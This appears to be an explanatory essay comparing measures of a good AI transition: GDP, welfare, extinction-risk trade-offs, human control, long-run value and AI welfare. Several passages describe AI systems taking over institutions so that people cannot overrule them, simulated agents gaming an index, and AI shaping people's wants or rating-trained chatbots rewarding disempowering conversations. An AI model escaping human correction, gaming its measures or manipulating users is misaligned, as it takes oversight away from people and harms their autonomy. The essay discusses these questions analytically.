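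Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. Trammell expects that most people will eventually live on investments or redistribution. Governments might even redistribute more than they do now, because high taxes can discourage people from working but wouldn't reduce the work robots do. In that case, a forecaster who tracked only wages would report a disaster while most people were doing well.

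But redistribution requires somebody with power to want it, and they might stop wanting it once the economy no longer needs workers. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy Restrepo describes, hardly anyone would notice. People would lose bargaining power, and many would also lose the sense that others need them, but neither loss would lower measured consumption.

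### How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth?

The choice of measure matters most when the harm is a small chance of losing everything. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He asks how long a society that wants the best outcome on average should keep using it.

In the simpler of his two models, each year of using the AI carries the same chance of extinction, δ. Another year is worthwhile as long as

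δ × v < g

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is worth 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should carry on. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop immediately. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the rule.

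As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and staying alive matters more, so v rises. At a risk of 1% a year, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists represent with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

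| γ | When society should stop | Years of using the AI | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Never | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | When consumption is 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | When consumption is 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | When consumption is 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The first row follows from the same rule as Jones's results but isn't one of them. It describes someone who wants the highest average consumption across all possible futures. For that person v is always 1, so a 1% risk is always worth taking for 10% growth. The average keeps rising by about 9% a year, even as extinction becomes almost certain. Anyone who used expected GDP as the goal would make the mistake of continuing to take this risk.

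People with different incomes should also disagree. If γ is 2, v is about 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person should accept even a 2% yearly risk, since the expected loss is 5% and the gain is 10%. The richer person should refuse even a 1% risk. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2011) found a similar pattern over time. As a society grows richer, it puts more weight on safety and may choose to grow more slowly.

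In Jones's second model, society runs the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption immediately | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
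| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and well-being today is 6, the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway.

The ceiling doesn't limit the gain from longer lives. In Jones's model, the weight on future well-being shrinks by 2% a year, half because people care less about later years and half because they may not live to see them. Halving the death rate slows the decline to 1.5% a year, which makes the future worth a third more. For that gain, society could accept up to a 25% chance of losing the future, even before counting any increase in consumption.

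Suppose everyone agreed that AI would bring 10% growth and a 20% chance of extinction. Someone who thought γ was close to 1 should go ahead, but someone who thought it was 2 should refuse unless AI would also halve the death rate. They could agree on every fact about the technology and still choose different policies because they used different measures.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because people have a longer future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure arises because longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones finds a limit of 50% in a simpler case where the number of births is fixed and people live twice as long.

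Jones finds it unappealing to be willing to risk almost anything for infinite consumption, and notes that many economists use values of γ above 1. But Trammell and Jones suggest that formulas with such values may undervalue new goods. If so, the acceptable risk would be closer to that in the top row of the table.

Jones's models leave out the option of making AI safer first. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds pauses, and a 2025 correction showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also prevents everything that would have come later.

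### Four ways the transition could end

Jones's models include only two outcomes, extinction and a richer version of today. The measures differ just as much on outcomes where people survive but lose control, or keep control but stay poor. The four futures below are deliberately simple.

In the first, people own shares in automated factories, work if they want to, and can still vote out a government or shut down an AI system. In the second, they have the same incomes and long lives, but AI systems run every institution and nobody can overrule them. In the third, governments have banned advanced AI, so people make their own decisions but still die of today's diseases. In the fourth, robots build factories that build more robots, while people are destitute or gone.

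| End state | Output | Energy and production | Compute and AI capability | Welfare | Human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich and in control | High | High | High | High | High |
| Rich without control | High | High | High | High for now | Lost |
| Poor and in control | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Growth with no human beneficiaries | High | High | High | Very low, or nobody left to measure | Lost |

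The best and worst of these futures get the same grade on output, energy and compute, and both rank above the future where people are poor but in control. The high grade on output isn't certain, since new goods could slow real GDP growth in a rich world.

Measuring both welfare and control distinguishes all four cases, which neither measure can do alone. Welfare figures can mislead in the fourth case if a few people survive in luxury. If a million people were each ten times better off than the average person today, average welfare would rise tenfold even though total welfare would fall to about 0.1% of today's level.

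The hardest comparison is between a rich world where people have lost control and a poor world where they have kept it. A poor world growing at 2% a year would be ten times richer after about 116 years, and its people could change their minds about AI in the meantime. People who had lost control might never get it back. But millions of people in the poor world would die of diseases that AI could have cured.

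### The people alive today

One standard for a good transition is whether it benefits the people who are alive when it happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to analyse superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If advanced medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a chance x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

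(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

An average can leave out a lot. At a 97% risk, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, but everyone will almost certainly die at once. A person who wanted above all to see their children grow up would be foolish to accept that risk.

Bostrom's fuller models allow AI to become safer over time. Waiting is then often worthwhile, but usually only for less than ten years, because people keep dying of other causes during the delay. Many of his scenarios favour developing AGI quickly and pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent.

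In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse this standard as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. The standard ignores everyone who might be born later. If humanity could last for millions of years, that leaves out nearly all the people who could lose their chance to exist.

### Keeping options open

A transition could also count as a success if it left people free to work out later what they want. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this condition "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) suggests that in a viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

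By this standard, a world that is rich but lacks control fails, however comfortable its people are. The poor world might pass, but it would fail if it faced a high risk of nuclear war or if the ban on AI depended on a world government that crushed dissent.

The advantage of this standard is that people can agree on it without agreeing on what the best future would be. Someone who wants to settle other planets and someone who wants a quiet life on Earth both have reason to keep the choice open. But a society that keeps all its options open never commits to anything, including ending poverty, and some options, such as building a devastating weapon, are better closed.

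### The value of the long-run future

The third standard is how good the future is in total, over as long as it lasts. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe is only part of making the future good. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia* and *Convergence and Compromise*.

MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives without a catastrophe from how good the future is if it does. Suppose that the chance of survival is 80% and that the future after survival would be only 10% as good as it could be. Making survival certain would then add

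20% × 10% = 2%

of the value of the best possible future. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add

80% × 90% = 72%

which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival.

If these numbers are roughly right, all four end states might be failures. Rich people in full control of their institutions could be delighted with their lives and still waste most of what was possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the likely result, because a truly excellent future is a narrow target and people won't necessarily aim for it.

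The multiple of 36 comes from comparing two complete solutions, and nobody knows how to achieve either. MacAskill accepts that improving the quality of the future is probably harder than reducing the risk of catastrophe, and he is not sure which should come first. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* finds the central argument surprisingly robust but considers much of the detail too speculative.

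The 10% figure can't come from data, since it compares a future that hasn't happened with an ideal that nobody can describe. Nobody could check a forecast of long-run value within a human lifetime either, so for forecasters the long-run standard is mainly a reason to care about other measures. It can explain why control or open options might be worth more than a few percent of GDP.

### Control and what people do with it

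MacAskill's argument also counts against treating human control as the goal. People could keep complete control and use it to wage wars, oppress minorities or let a small group rule forever. On this view, control is valuable only for what people do with it, so a transition that preserved it could still go very badly.

It could even follow that people should hand over power to an AI with better values than their own. Forethought's essay lists giving AI "good, reflective values", rather than just making it obedient, among the most promising ways to improve the future. If that worked perfectly, the world that is rich but not under human control might be better than the one where people are in charge.

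People would have to judge the AI's values before handing over power, and they could not correct a mistake afterwards. Keeping control guards against that risk, so it is valuable even if the AI's values turn out to be good. But it only protects people if those in control are willing to notice mistakes and fix them. A dictator with perfect control over AI would protect nobody else, which is why Forethought's list also includes preventing the concentration of power.

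Some people would value making their own decisions even if an AI always made better ones, just as many adults would refuse a wise guardian. For them, losing control is a harm in itself, and no improvement in income or health fully makes up for it.

### Does the welfare of AI systems count?

If only people count, the fourth end state looks like the worst because no people benefit from it. But if the machines had experiences that could go well or badly, a world of automated factories might contain an enormous amount of happiness or suffering.

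The welfare of AI systems could be decisive even if each system mattered very little, because there could be so many of them. If there were 100 AI systems for every person, and the welfare of each counted for 1% as much as a person's, AI systems would matter as much in total as humanity does. Whether the transition went well would then depend partly on how people treated them. A future in which people were rich and in control could be a disaster if it relied on machines that suffered.

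None of the usual methods can measure this. Most AI systems don't own money or choose their work, so economists can't estimate a value of a statistical life for them. Asking the systems would reveal little, because training shapes what they say about themselves.

Researchers mostly leave open how much weight a measure should give AI systems. Bostrom sets the question aside in his analysis of timing, although he considers it important. Forethought lists the rights of digital beings among the subjects people should start working on now. Waiting for better evidence doesn't avoid the choice, because an index that counts only people already gives AI systems a weight of zero.

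### Valuing economies by flourishing

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, proposes that economists define the value of a company, a policy or an AI system as how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The definition takes into account who benefits and whether the gains stay within environmental limits.

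Ruan argues that AGI could break four links that economists rely on:

- production may no longer need human labour, so wages stop spreading income;
- prices may reveal even less about social value, since something very useful can cost almost nothing;
- people's choices may reveal less about what is good for them, because AI can shape their wants as well as satisfy them;
- output may grow while health, trust or people's power to run their own lives declines.

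The third link is a problem for GDP, and also for GDP-B and other welfare measures based on people's choices. If AI systems learned to make people want whatever was profitable, people would seem to gain welfare each time they got it. Ruan's theory could in principle distinguish these apparent gains from real ones, because it takes into account whether people can still form their own goals.

Ruan would keep GDP, prices and profits as partial signals and doesn't want any single number to replace them. Under the theory, if one area, such as health or personal freedom, falls below a critical threshold, gains elsewhere can't make up the loss. The theory covers people and the planet for now, and Ruan says credible evidence of AI sentience would require a revision.

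Ruan's framework has no equations or data yet. Two economists could agree on its definition and still give the same country opposite grades, because they would have to choose the thresholds, the time span and the comparison themselves. Ruan sensibly thinks those choices should come before the formulas, but a forecaster can't use the theory until someone has made those choices.

### One index or several indicators

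A single index has the advantage of giving an overall verdict. Jones could say when to stop using a dangerous AI only because his model converts consumption, length of life and extinction into the same unit. A list of indicators would show faster growth, longer lives and a 5% chance of extinction, but readers would have to decide whether the gains justified the risk.

The conversion also hides losses in one area that are offset by gains in another. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes an index that multiplies scores for agency, well-being and economic stability. Multiplying is stricter than averaging, because a zero in any area makes the whole index zero. Above zero, though, the areas can still offset one another. If a country's agency score fell from 0.8 to 0.4 while its well-being score rose from 0.4 to 0.8, its index would stay the same, with economic stability unchanged.

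The danger is greater when governments or AI systems start to pursue the index. Once people treat a measure as a target, it tends to stop measuring what they wanted it to, which economists call Goodhart's law. A school that wants higher test scores may drop art lessons or encourage weak students to stay home on test day.

Kandasamy saw this happen in a simulation. Software agents that followed rules derived from the formula ended up close to the level of automation he had intended. But agents that learned by trial and error got a good score by combining a lot of automation with little redistribution, which defeated the index's purpose. He concludes that the index needs a separate minimum level of redistribution, which governments would enforce whatever the total score.

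The simulation is small and uses Kandasamy's own formula, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a real economy. But the problem is likely to grow as AI improves, because a better optimiser finds more ways to raise a measure without serving its purpose. Companies already face a version of this problem with chatbots, since training models only on users' ratings could reward the potentially disempowering conversations that users tended to rate highly in Sharma and colleagues' study.

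Several indicators are harder to exploit than a single one, because a trick that raises one may lower another. For example, someone would notice if well-being rose while redistribution and wages both fell. But a long list makes it easier to choose a convenient verdict. A government could point to output in one year and life expectancy in the next, and with a dozen indicators it would nearly always have something good to report. People can prevent some of this by deciding in advance which results would count as failure.

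Kandasamy's minimum and Ruan's thresholds are compromises between the two approaches. They allow trade-offs among most things but protect a few with a floor. A floor works fairly well for income or redistribution, where a government can guarantee a definite amount, but it is much harder to apply to risk. If the rule were that AI must not add any chance of extinction, nobody could prove that a powerful system met it. If the rule allowed a 1% chance, someone would have to explain why 1% was acceptable and 5% was not, which would bring back the trade-off the floor was supposed to avoid.
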